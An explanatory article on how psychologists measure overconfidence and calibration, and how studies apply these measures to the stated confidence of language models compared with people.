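# Human overconfidence research and the confidence of language models

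## What overconfidence means and how it is measured

Overconfidence is being surer of a judgement than its accuracy justifies. Psychologists have studied it for half a century, mostly with general-knowledge questions. Participants answer each question and say how likely their answer is to be right, and the experimenter compares their confidence with their accuracy over many questions. Confidence usually exceeds accuracy, and scholars have used that finding to help explain wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock-market bubbles.

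Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer the same kinds of questions as people in overconfidence studies and attach a probability to each answer. People tend to act on answers that sound sure and check those that sound hesitant, so it matters whether a model's confidence reflects its accuracy, especially when it contradicts the user. Research on people has identified errors to look for in models and some remedies. But comparing models with people requires consistent measures, and even psychologists have used "overconfidence" to mean several different things.

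### Calibration, discrimination and the scores

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a person or model gives in words or numbers. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at each confidence level. With perfect calibration, 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

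*Probabilistic Mental Models* (Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting, 1991) defines overconfidence as average confidence minus the percentage of right answers. If someone answers ten questions, says they are 80% confident each time and gets six right, their overconfidence is 80 minus 60, or 20 percentage points. When the difference is negative, the person is underconfident.

An average of this kind can hide errors that cancel. Someone who says 90% on half the questions and 50% on the other half, and gets 70% right in both halves, has an overconfidence of zero and poor calibration. Computer scientists therefore prefer the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin without its sign, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

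$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf is the mean confidence in the bin. The person with the two halves has an ECE of 20 points. ECE depends somewhat on where the researcher sets the borders between bins, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that papers rarely justify this choice.

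The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, each of the six right answers adds $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ and each of the four wrong ones adds $0.8^2=0.64$. The sum is 2.80, and dividing by the ten answers gives a score of 0.28. Had the person said 60% every time, the score would have been 0.24. If all answers have the same confidence $c$ and a share $a$ of them are right, the Brier score equals $(c-a)^2+a(1-a)$. The second term does not depend on the stated confidence. The first is the squared overconfidence, which is zero only when $c=a$. Here it is $0.2^2=0.04$, the difference between the two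 scores.

The same algebra makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule, which means that people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Without such a rule, they may have reasons to report something else. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that apparent over- or underconfidence in people can be the best policy given their rewards, for instance when a confident mistake is penalized far more than a hesitant one.

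In the example, stating 60% confidence in every answer removes the overconfidence but, like stating 80% for every answer, doesn't show which four are wrong. Both approaches lack discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, an AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect separation. The table adds two more ways of stating confidence in ten answers, six of them right.

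| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all ten | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 100% on five (four right), 60% on five (two right) | 20 points | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

The second and fourth rows have the same Brier score for different reasons. Confidence in the second row is right on average but doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, while in the fourth row it does help but is 20 points too high. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration in practice, because a model that inflates all its confidence scores equally keeps the same AUROC. That seems too harsh, because a user who knows about a constant inflation can subtract it. If a model gives every answer the same confidence,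 no correction can show which answers are more likely to be wrong.

The confidence that language models state often barely varies. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether their answers are right or wrong.

These measures can mislead when used to compare people with models, for two reasons. First, Steyvers and Peters warn that most measures of discrimination, including AUROC, tend to rise with accuracy, so whoever answers more questions correctly may look better at telling right answers from wrong ones simply because they are more accurate. Second, calibration depends on the mix of questions. Someone who is 70% confident in every answer, and is right on 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, is perfectly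 calibrated over an equal mix. But they are 20 points underconfident on the easy questions and 20 points overconfident on the hard ones, which is an extreme version of what psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

### Three forms of overconfidence

All of these scores start from confidence in single answers. Much of the research on humans instead has participants estimate their total score or their rank in the class, or give a range around a number. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) reviewed the psychological studies and found three definitions of overconfidence. By their count, roughly 64% of the empirical papers dealt with overestimation, 31% with overprecision and 5% with overplacement, though many more papers study overplacement under the name "better-than-average" research.

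Overestimation is believing one's performance to be better than it is. A student who thinks she got five of ten quiz questions right, and got three, overestimates by two. Overplacement is believing one's standing relative to others to be better than it is, as when a student guesses that hers was the best score in the class and half the class beat her. If $E[X_i]$ is the score she expects for herself, $E[X_j]$ the score she expects for another student, and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the real scores, then

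$$\text{overestimation}=E[X_i]-x_i$$

$$\text{overplacement}=(E[X_i]-E[X_j])-(x_i-x_j)$$

The second formula ends by subtracting the actual difference in scores, so someone who correctly thinks she did two points better than a classmate has not overplaced herself.

Overprecision is being surer of a belief than its accuracy warrants. The person assigns too much probability to a narrow range of values, so the error is in the spread of the belief, while overestimation and overplacement concern its centre. In Moore and Healy's example, a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 out of 10, but twenty of them scored above 5, when at most ten should have. More often, researchers ask people for a range that should contain some quantity with 90% probability, then measure coverage, the share of ranges that contain it.

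A person can be overconfident in one of these three senses and underconfident in another. A student who is certain that she scored 5 out of 10, but who scored 8, underestimates herself by three points. She is also overprecise, because she gave a wrong score a probability of 100%. If she believes that her neighbour scored 7, when he scored 6, she also underplaces herself by four points, since she thinks she is two points behind him and is actually two points ahead. A classmate who considers every score from 1 to 9 equally likely also expects 5 on average. If he too scored 8, he underestimates himself by the same three points, but he is not overprecise.

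Moore and Healy measured all three forms in the same people in a quiz experiment and concluded that the forms are distinct, not symptoms of one trait. *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (Li, Hale and Moore, 2025) found some stability within individuals across topics and over time, but little agreement between different measures of overprecision in the same person. A claim that people or models are overconfident therefore means little unless we know what the experimenter asked. For example, a model whose ranges are too narrow may or may not overestimate its quiz score.

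### What "how sure are you?" leaves open

Asking people how confident they are in an individual answer is the most common question in the human research, and also the most ambiguous. Moore and Healy estimate that about 74% of studies on overestimation used it. Their example comes from a 1977 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, which asked people whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and how likely their answer was to be right, from 50% to 100%.

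Suppose a participant reports 95% confidence on many such questions and gets 75% of them right. She thinks she did better than she did, which is overestimation, and she is too certain of what she knows, which is overprecision. The data cannot show how much of the 20-point gap comes from each error, because on a single question the two are the same. The score on one question is either 1 or 0, so a single probability $p$ determines both the expected score, $p$, and the variance of the score, $p(1-p)$. Raising $p$ from 75% to 95% therefore raises the expected score and reduces the variance.

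Distinguishing overestimation of one's performance from excessive certainty about it requires a task on which a person could be too sure of having done badly. A two-option question does not allow this. Someone who answered that absinthe is a precious stone, but was too sure that this was wrong, would be too sure that it is a liqueur and would change her answer. Open questions loosen the constraint a little because confidence can fall below 50%, but a single number still has to express both how well a person thinks she did and how sure she is of that.

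The remedy is to also ask people how many of the ten they got right and how likely each possible score from 0 to 10 is. Researchers can then measure overestimation by comparing the average score implied by those probabilities with the real score. They can measure overprecision by comparing the spread of the probabilities with how far real scores fall from the expected ones. The student who was certain of a 5 and the classmate who thought anything from 1 to 9 possible would both estimate a 5, but they would assign very different probabilities to the possible scores.

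People's confidence in single answers can be inconsistent with their estimate of how many they got right. Someone who gives each of ten answers 80% confidence should expect a score of 8, but may well say 6 when asked afterwards for a total. Moore and Healy cite earlier work by Gigerenzer and colleagues in which people showed more overconfidence when they gave probabilities for single answers than when they estimated how many they had got right. They suggest that overprecision, which affects only the judgements about single answers, may explain the difference. When an experiment on people or models reports only confidence in single answers, "overconfidence" means the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which combines overestimation and overprecision.

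### How to obtain a model's confidence

Psychologists measure a person's confidence by asking how confident they are. Researchers can do the same with a language model by prompting it for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. They can also use two methods that don't require the model to state its confidence.

One method uses the probabilities a language model assigns to its output. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This product tends to shrink as answers get longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the product is 0.36 and the geometric mean is 0.6. On a multiple-choice question, researchers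 can simply use the probability of the answer's letter, such as "B". In a variant called P(True), they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of the token "true".

These numbers are exact, but they give the probability of a string of words in a particular context, which is not necessarily the probability that the answer is correct. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested the effect of context on the token probabilities of answers from five open models to four sets of questions. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer. With the bare question, the token scores averaged 0.149 and barely separated right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.568. With the prompt that had originally produced the answers, the average was 0.732 and the AUROC was 0.757. Stated confidence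 had an AUROC of 0.702, which was better than token probability with the bare question but worse than token probability with the original prompt.

The other method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how often the answers agree. If seven out of ten answers are the same, the confidence in that answer is 70%. The two methods can also be combined. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, takes the majority answer among several attempts and averages the confidence the model stated in the attempts that gave that answer.

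A model can repeat the same mistake ten times, so agreement among its answers doesn't guarantee that they are correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the methods on 50 difficult science questions with GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Agreement had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, these differences could easily be due to chance, and none of the three methods was good enough to use alone for deciding when the model should decline to answer.

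Only the model's own statement of confidence matches the human experiments, in which participants reported how confident they were in their own answers, for example "80%". Experimenters did not infer that confidence from brain activity or by asking the same question repeatedly. Steyvers and Peters likewise call explicit statements the true test. They compare the indirect measures with research on rats, which treats the time an animal will wait for a reward as a sign of its confidence. Stated confidence also matters in practice because people who consult an assistant see its text and not its token probabilities.

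The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with one another. This is a human counterpart to agreement among a model's repeated answers, but it is a theory of where confidence comes from rather than a measure of it. If a model's stated confidence arises in a similar way, that would bear on whether people and models err for the same reason, but the agreement rate would still not be a substitute for the stated confidence.

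*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations of stated confidence found systematic overconfidence, large effects of prompt wording, and no way of asking that works best everywhere. When a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, the model may lack usable information about its own errors, or it may have some that its stated confidence doesn't convey. Steyvers and Peters favour the second explanation, because token probabilities have tended to separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. This evidence calls for some caution, because Kim and Kang found that the size and even the direction of that advantage can depend on where the token probabilities are read.

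Developers publish little about how well calibrated their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 included some. Most of the evidence on models comes from outside researchers, who often study small or older systems because these cost less to run and can be inspected when their weights are public.

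## The hard-easy effect in quiz questions

People tend to be overconfident about hard quiz questions and less overconfident, or even underconfident, about easy ones. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to this hard-easy effect in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* (1977). Their general-knowledge questions offered two answers, so confidence ran from 50% for a pure guess to 100% for certainty.

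Participants who knew more tended to be more confident, but their confidence rose more slowly than their accuracy. They were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. They were best calibrated when they got about 80% right. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, later described the underlying problem as people being insensitive to how much they know, which usually shows up as overconfidence.

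Psychologists plot such results as a calibration curve, which shows the share of right answers at each level of stated confidence. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. People's curves are usually flatter, because they are right more than half the time when they say they are guessing and sometimes wrong when they say they are certain. On harder questions, accuracy falls at most levels of confidence, so more of the curve lies below the diagonal.

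Early explanations attributed the effect to the way people think. One was that people search their memory mainly for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, point out that this habit should produce overconfidence on all questions, so to explain underconfidence on easy ones, it would have to become a habit of looking for contrary evidence once accuracy passes 75%. They argue that most of the effect comes from statistics and the choice of questions.

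### How chance, noise and trick questions produce the effect

Suppose that 256 questions are all equally difficult. Four people answer each question, and each of them has a 75% chance of being right and states 75% confidence, so everyone is perfectly calibrated. By luck, all four people will be right on some questions and only one or two on others. A researcher who doesn't know the true difficulty, and sorts the questions by how many people got them right, can expect these results:

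| People right, out of four | Expected number of questions | Observed accuracy | Stated confidence | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | 100% | 75% | −25 points |
| 3 | 108 | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 2 | 54 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 1 | 12 | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 0 | 1 | 0% | 75% | 75 points |

The table shows a strong hard-easy effect even though the people in it don't have one. The effect appears because the researcher uses the same answers both to decide which questions are hard and to calculate overconfidence. An unlucky run of wrong answers makes a question look hard and the people who answered it look overconfident. The researcher could avoid this by using two people's answers to sort the questions and the other two people's answers to measure overconfidence. On the questions that the first pair missed, the second pair would still be right 75% of the time. More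 data also helps, because with 400 people per question, observed accuracy would rarely be more than 4 or 5 points from 75%.

Juslin and colleagues call this problem linear dependency. It also arises when researchers sort people or topics by their scores. Juslin and colleagues found only a few earlier studies that had controlled for it or for the other statistical problems they describe.

Noise in people's confidence can produce the hard-easy effect even when the researcher knows the true difficulty in advance. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu made the general argument in *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994). For example, a quiz might have equal numbers of easy questions, which a person has a 90% chance of getting right, and hard ones, which she has a 60% chance of getting right. She knows these odds, but a third of the time she mistakes one kind of question for the other. Her average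 confidence is then 70% on the hard questions, which is 10 points too high, and 80% on the easy ones, which is 10 points too low. Over the whole quiz she is 75% confident and 75% accurate. Her calibration curve is also too flat, because only 80% of her answers at 90% confidence are right, while 70% of those at 60% confidence are.

The ends of the scale also contribute to the hard-easy effect. Suppose a person's stated confidence varies randomly by 10 points up or down around what she believes. If she is certain, she can't write 110%, so she writes 100% or 90%, and averages 95%. If she is guessing, on a scale that starts at 50%, she writes 50% or 60%, and averages 55%. In the extreme case, someone who picks numbers at random between 50% and 100% will average 75% on every set of questions. She will look overconfident on any set where her accuracy is below 75% and underconfident on any set where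 it is above. The crossover that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found is therefore close to the one that random answers would produce.

Juslin and colleagues took almost 40,000 answers collected in their own laboratory and fitted a model that combines such random errors. The model's calibration curve differed from the real one by about 3 percentage points on average, so random error could account for the curve's shape. But the model was fitted to the same data it explains, so the match doesn't rule out other causes.

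Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting argued in their 1991 paper that the effect comes from how the questions are chosen. In their theory, people who don't know an answer rely on rules of thumb learned from experience, and their confidence reflects how often the rule works. Someone may have learned, for instance, that the capital is the largest city in about 80% of countries. If she applies that rule with 80% confidence to twenty countries drawn at random, she will get about sixteen right. But quiz writers like surprising answers. If ten of the twenty countries are ones like Australia and Brazil, whose capitals are not their largest cities, she will get ten right and look 30 points overconfident. If all twenty follow the rule, she will get every question right and look 20 points underconfident.

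Several experiments supported this theory. Juslin reported in 1993 that people were well calibrated on questions drawn at random from a natural set, whether or not the topics were familiar. Critics such as Griffin and Tversky replied that random questions are easier than selected ones, so the good calibration was another case of the hard-easy effect. Juslin and colleagues then reviewed experiments with two-option general-knowledge questions and found that the difference between random and selected questions remained after they allowed for difficulty. When they controlled for scale ends and linear dependency, the hard-easy effect nearly disappeared.

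In a review of the field, Harvey (1997) objected that proponents of the statistical account seemed to use "overconfidence" to mean something different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. He concluded that no single theory covered all the influences on confidence.

Some of the effect survives when the experimenter fixes the difficulty in advance. Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, had 410 people solve anagrams at preset levels of difficulty and estimate their chances of passing each level. Participants were underconfident about the easy level and overconfident about the harder ones. Luck in sorting can't explain this, but noise can, as in the example of the person who mistakes hard questions for easy ones. Juslin and colleagues accept that a pattern of this kind is real, meaning that it would appear again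 with new questions. They doubt that "bias" is the right word for it, since someone who can't tell how hard a test is can reasonably expect a score close to her usual one.

In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) worked out mathematically when the effect appears and concluded that almost any judge will show it in almost any realistic situation. Its presence therefore doesn't distinguish one kind of judge from another or support a particular theory of confidence. Likewise, finding the effect in a language model is little evidence of whether the model resembles a person. It is more informative to measure how much the model's confidence changes with difficulty and whether its confidence is too high on average.

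### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, measured the effect in eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Don Moore, a coauthor, also wrote *The Trouble With Overconfidence* with Healy. The team preregistered the study, committing in advance to a set of analyses and to reporting the results. They list their departures from the plan, the most important of which was a new way of scoring one of the tests. They describe the comparison between hard and easy question sets, which was not in the plan, as post hoc.

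Developers market five of the eleven as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six are what the team calls chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On most tests the team asked each model for brief reasoning, an answer and the probability that the answer was correct. For multiple-choice questions the team asked for a probability for every option.

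Across all the questions, the models' average confidence in their preferred answer was 88%, and 79% of the answers were right. The overconfidence of 9 points varied greatly between tests, as the averages of the eleven models' results show:

| Question set | Task | Questions analysed | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science questions | 995 | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
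| SAT-EN | Questions about a reading passage | 173 | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 82% | 92% | 10 points |
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law school test | 86 | 59% | 84% | 25 points |
| LifeEval | Predicting age at death | 751 | 53% | 61% | 7 points |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 1,790 | 52% | 69% | 17 points |

Weighted by the number of questions, these rows average 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the published averages, but the gap is still 9 points. A different mix of questions would change that gap. If the team had used only SciQ and SAT-EN, they would have reported that language models are underconfident.

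The easy sets produced underconfidence and most of the harder ones produced overconfidence, much as in people. Luck in sorting the sets by difficulty can't explain a pattern this large, because each accuracy figure is based on many questions and eleven models. But the sets also differ in format. BoolQ offers two options, SciQ four and LSAT-AR five. On HaluEval, the models received an answer instead of producing one. The prompt described it as their own, and they gave the probability that it was correct. The researchers had planted false answers in half the cases, so the accuracy of 52% reflects the mix of correct and false answers in the test, not its difficulty.

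LSAT-AR allows a cleaner comparison, because the models faced the same puzzles and their scores fell into two distinct groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1 each got more than 95% right, and their confidence averaged 94%. The other seven averaged 37% right and 78% confidence. Accuracy therefore differed by 59 points between the groups, but confidence by only 16. GPT-4o was 86% confident and got 36% right. The sample is small because the team analysed only puzzles to which every model had given a usable answer, which left 86 of the 230. Across the study, they also dropped 54 responses in which a model answered "maybe" or said it wasn't sure, which may have removed some of the best-judged expressions of doubt.

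### Setting the difficulty with life tables

The team designed LifeEval to vary only the difficulty of the questions. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also gives the probability that its guess is within a set radius of the truth, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. It is much easier to guess an 80-year-old man's age at death to within 20 years than a 25-year-old man's to within one year.

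The researchers calculated the real probability from the life tables of the US Social Security Administration, which give the chance $q_i(s)$ that a person of sex $s$ who reaches age $i$ will die at that age. For someone who has reached age $a$, the probability that a guess $k$ is within $r$ years of the truth is

$$p(k,r\mid a,s)=\sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r}S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s),\qquad S_i(a,s)=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr)$$

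Here $S_i$ is the chance of surviving to age $i$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman has reached 98. Of women who reach 98, 30% die at that age, and of those who reach 99, 35% die at 99. Her chance of dying at 98 is 0.30, and her chance of dying at 99 is $0.70\times0.35=0.245$. A guess of 98 with a radius of one year covers both ages, so it has a 54.5% chance of being right.

For each question, the team defined difficulty as one minus the probability that the best possible guess would succeed, which they could calculate before any model answered. The models' accuracy is also a calculated probability rather than a count of right answers, so luck affects neither measure and the sorting problem can't arise. Trick questions can't explain the results either, because the test varies age, sex and radius systematically. The best possible guesses would have succeeded 56.8% of the time on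 average, and ten of the eleven models scored between 53% and 55%, so differences in calibration between those ten come almost entirely from their confidence.

With a radius of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and their guesses had a 9.6% chance of being right. With a radius of twenty years, confidence was 80.5% and the chance of being right was 92.0%. The models were therefore 24.6 points overconfident at the hardest level and 11.5 points underconfident at the easiest. Between these levels, confidence rose by about 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in the chance of being right.

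Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, as Erev and colleagues did for people. Simple noise doesn't explain these numbers well. If a model's confidence varied at random around the right probability, the errors would mostly cancel in the average, except near the ends of the scale. For the average to rise from 9.6% to 34.2% at the hardest level, confidence would have to err by nearly 60 points up or down, with the downward errors stopping at zero. A more natural explanation is that models don't adjust their confidence enough to the radius, and the results for individual models support this.

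For each model, the team regressed overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means overconfidence is the same at every level of difficulty. A coefficient of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, so every point of lost accuracy becomes a point of overconfidence. Subtracting the coefficient from 1 gives roughly the share of a change in difficulty that shows up in a model's confidence, because nearly all the guesses were close to the best possible.

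| Model | Group | Coefficient | Approximate change in confidence per 10 points of real probability | Answers with strong signs of life-table knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.053 | 9.5 | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 0.092 | 9.1 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Reasoning | 0.180 | 8.2 | 0.1% |
| GPT-o3 | Reasoning | 0.189 | 8.1 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Chat | 0.192 | 8.1 | 34.9% |
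| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 0.327 | 6.7 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 0.604 | 4.0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 0.782 | 2.2 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat | 0.874 | 1.3 | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.941 | 0.6 | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Chat | 0.996 | 0.0 | 0% |

The average coefficient is 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models. Claude Haiku 3's average confidence was about 80% and hardly changed whether its guess had to be within one year or twenty. The two groups overlap, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a chat model, had a lower coefficient than Claude Sonnet 4, a reasoning model. Without Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chat average would be 0.84. Its high score on the logic puzzles suggests that it also reasoned at length, even though it is classed as a chat model. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because many of the reasoning models are newer and more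 capable in other ways.

Some models had probably seen the public life tables in training, as the last column of the table suggests. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check each response for signs that the model knew specific values from the life tables. It found strong signs in 22% of responses, mostly from models with low coefficients. When the team analysed only the responses with no such signs, the averages hardly changed, at 0.197 and 0.728. But that left only 45 responses from DeepSeek-R1, 36 from GPT-o3 and 35 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-o3's coefficient rose to 0.412. The two Claude Sonnet models are better evidence that some models do adjust their confidence to difficulty without relying on memorised values. They showed almost no strong signs of knowing the life tables, and their coefficients on the remaining responses were 0.177 and 0.264, well below GPT-4o's 0.598. DeepSeek-R1's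 near-perfect result, however, may be largely due to memorisation.

A good result on LifeEval also may not carry over to ordinary questions. Nobody can know when a particular stranger will die, and the radius in a LifeEval question is an obvious clue to how uncertain the model should be. In a quiz, the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's own knowledge, and there may be no such clue. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-lowest coefficient on LifeEval, but on BoolQ it was 99% confident and got 85% right. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident on LifeEval, but on HaluEval it gave the supplied answers an average 96% probability of being correct, when barely half were.

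No people took LifeEval, so it can't show whether models respond to difficulty more or less than people do. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu et al., 2025) compared the two directly and found that models respond less. The LifeEval averages are also a poor guide to any current assistant, because developers have released several generations since these eleven models, and coefficients ranged from 0.05 to almost 1 even among models released within about two years of each other.

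### People and models on the same questions

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, gave people and models the same questions. They produced 10,000 yes-or-no questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training by combining facts from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, with logical rules. For instance, if something is in Kyoto and Kyoto is in Japan, a program can derive that the thing is in Japan and ask whether that is true. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-o1, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B.

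For the human comparison, the researchers checked 2,000 of the questions by hand for ambiguity and recruited participants online. Each participant answered ten questions and rated their confidence from 0% to 100%. The analysis included 545 of the 588 people who finished, leaving out those who often reported confidence below 50%, which makes little sense with only two possible answers.

Participants could win a bonus under rules that rewarded them for stating their confidence honestly. The computer drew a random number between 0 and 100. If the number was lower than a participant's stated confidence, the participant won if the answer was right. Otherwise, the number was the participant's percentage chance of winning. Someone who was 70% sure but claimed 90% would therefore reduce her chance of winning whenever the number fell between 70 and 90. With a draw of 80, for example, she would have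 a 70% chance instead of the 80% she would have had by stating her true confidence.

On the 2,000 shared questions, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence | Accuracy when 100% confident | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 70% | 4 points | 81% | 0.52 |
| GPT-o1 | 81% | 96% | 15 points | 92% | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 94% | 26 points | 84% | 2.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 85% | 24 points | 84% | 1.55 |
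| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 95% | 33 points | 64% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 95% | 60 points | 42% | 1.49 |

GPT-4o was about as accurate as the people but far more overconfident. People gave a confidence of 50%, meaning they were guessing, for nearly 35% of their answers, while the models rarely went far below 90%. The comparison is not quite even, because only the people had a reason to report their confidence carefully. The questions may also be misleading in the way that Gigerenzer and colleagues described. GPT-3.5 got only 35% right, and random guessing would have got about 50%, so something about the questions must have led it to the wrong answers.

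The slope in the last column is the change in accuracy for each point of change in stated confidence, so perfect calibration gives a slope of 1. When people's confidence fell by 10 points, their accuracy fell by only 5, and they were right 54% of the time when they said they were guessing. When GPT-4o's stated confidence fell by 10 points, its accuracy fell by more than 26, so its overconfidence grew from 16 points at 100% stated confidence to about 32 points at 90%.

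Sun and colleagues interpret these steep slopes as a stark form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, Kruger and Dunning's 1999 finding that the people who perform worst overestimate themselves the most. They argue that a person who recognises the name of a Roman emperor may realise that she knows little about Roman history, while a model has no comparable way to detect gaps in its training data and so becomes more biased as topics become less familiar. By their measure, the effect is stronger in the more advanced models.

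The usual evidence for the Dunning-Kruger effect is open to the same statistical objection as the hard-easy effect. If the 256 questions in the earlier example were 256 equally able people who each answered four questions, luck alone would make the lowest scorers appear to overestimate themselves and the highest scorers appear to underestimate themselves. But Sun and colleagues measured accuracy at each level of stated confidence rather than sorting by score, and there noise has the opposite effect. In the example of the person who mistakes hard questions for easy ones, her confidence ranged from 60% to 90% but her accuracy only from 70% to 80%, a slope of one third. Because noise flattens slopes, it can't explain slopes above 1, but it may explain the human slope of 0.52, especially since the researchers pooled hundreds of people who may have used the scale differently.

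The slopes have a simpler explanation than a Dunning-Kruger effect. The models' confidence ratings nearly all fell in a narrow band at the top of the scale, so a small drop in confidence corresponded to a large drop in accuracy. A steep slope therefore suggests that a model's confidence contains useful information but is badly scaled. GPT-4o's confidence accounted for 9% of the variation in whether its answers were right, compared with 5% for people and 0.3% for Llama 3.2 3B, whose slope was the closest to the human one. A steeper slope also doesn't mean more overconfidence. At a stated confidence of 90%, GPT-3.5 was overconfident by about 63 points, twice as much as GPT-4o.

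A pattern closer to the original Dunning-Kruger effect does appear between models. GPT-3.5 was the least accurate and most overconfident, while GPT-o1 was the most accurate and least overconfident. Each model answered 2,000 questions, so luck can't explain the pattern. But four of the five models had an average confidence of 94% to 96%, whatever their accuracy, so the less accurate ones were almost bound to be more overconfident. Claude Haiku 3's confidence was similarly insensitive to the radius in LifeEval.

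People's confidence also had little correlation with the models' (0.08), so a model's confidence is not necessarily low on a question that a user finds hard. In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues analyzed data from 1,161 people who answered ten questions. Some then saw the answer of GPT-4o, GPT-o1 or Llama 3.1 to each question and could revise their own. Compared with a control group, their accuracy rose by 5.6 points and their overconfidence by 4.2. In another group, which also saw the model's stated confidence, accuracy rose by 7.1 points and overconfidence by 7.6. Only the rise in overconfidence was significantly larger than in the group that saw the answers alone.

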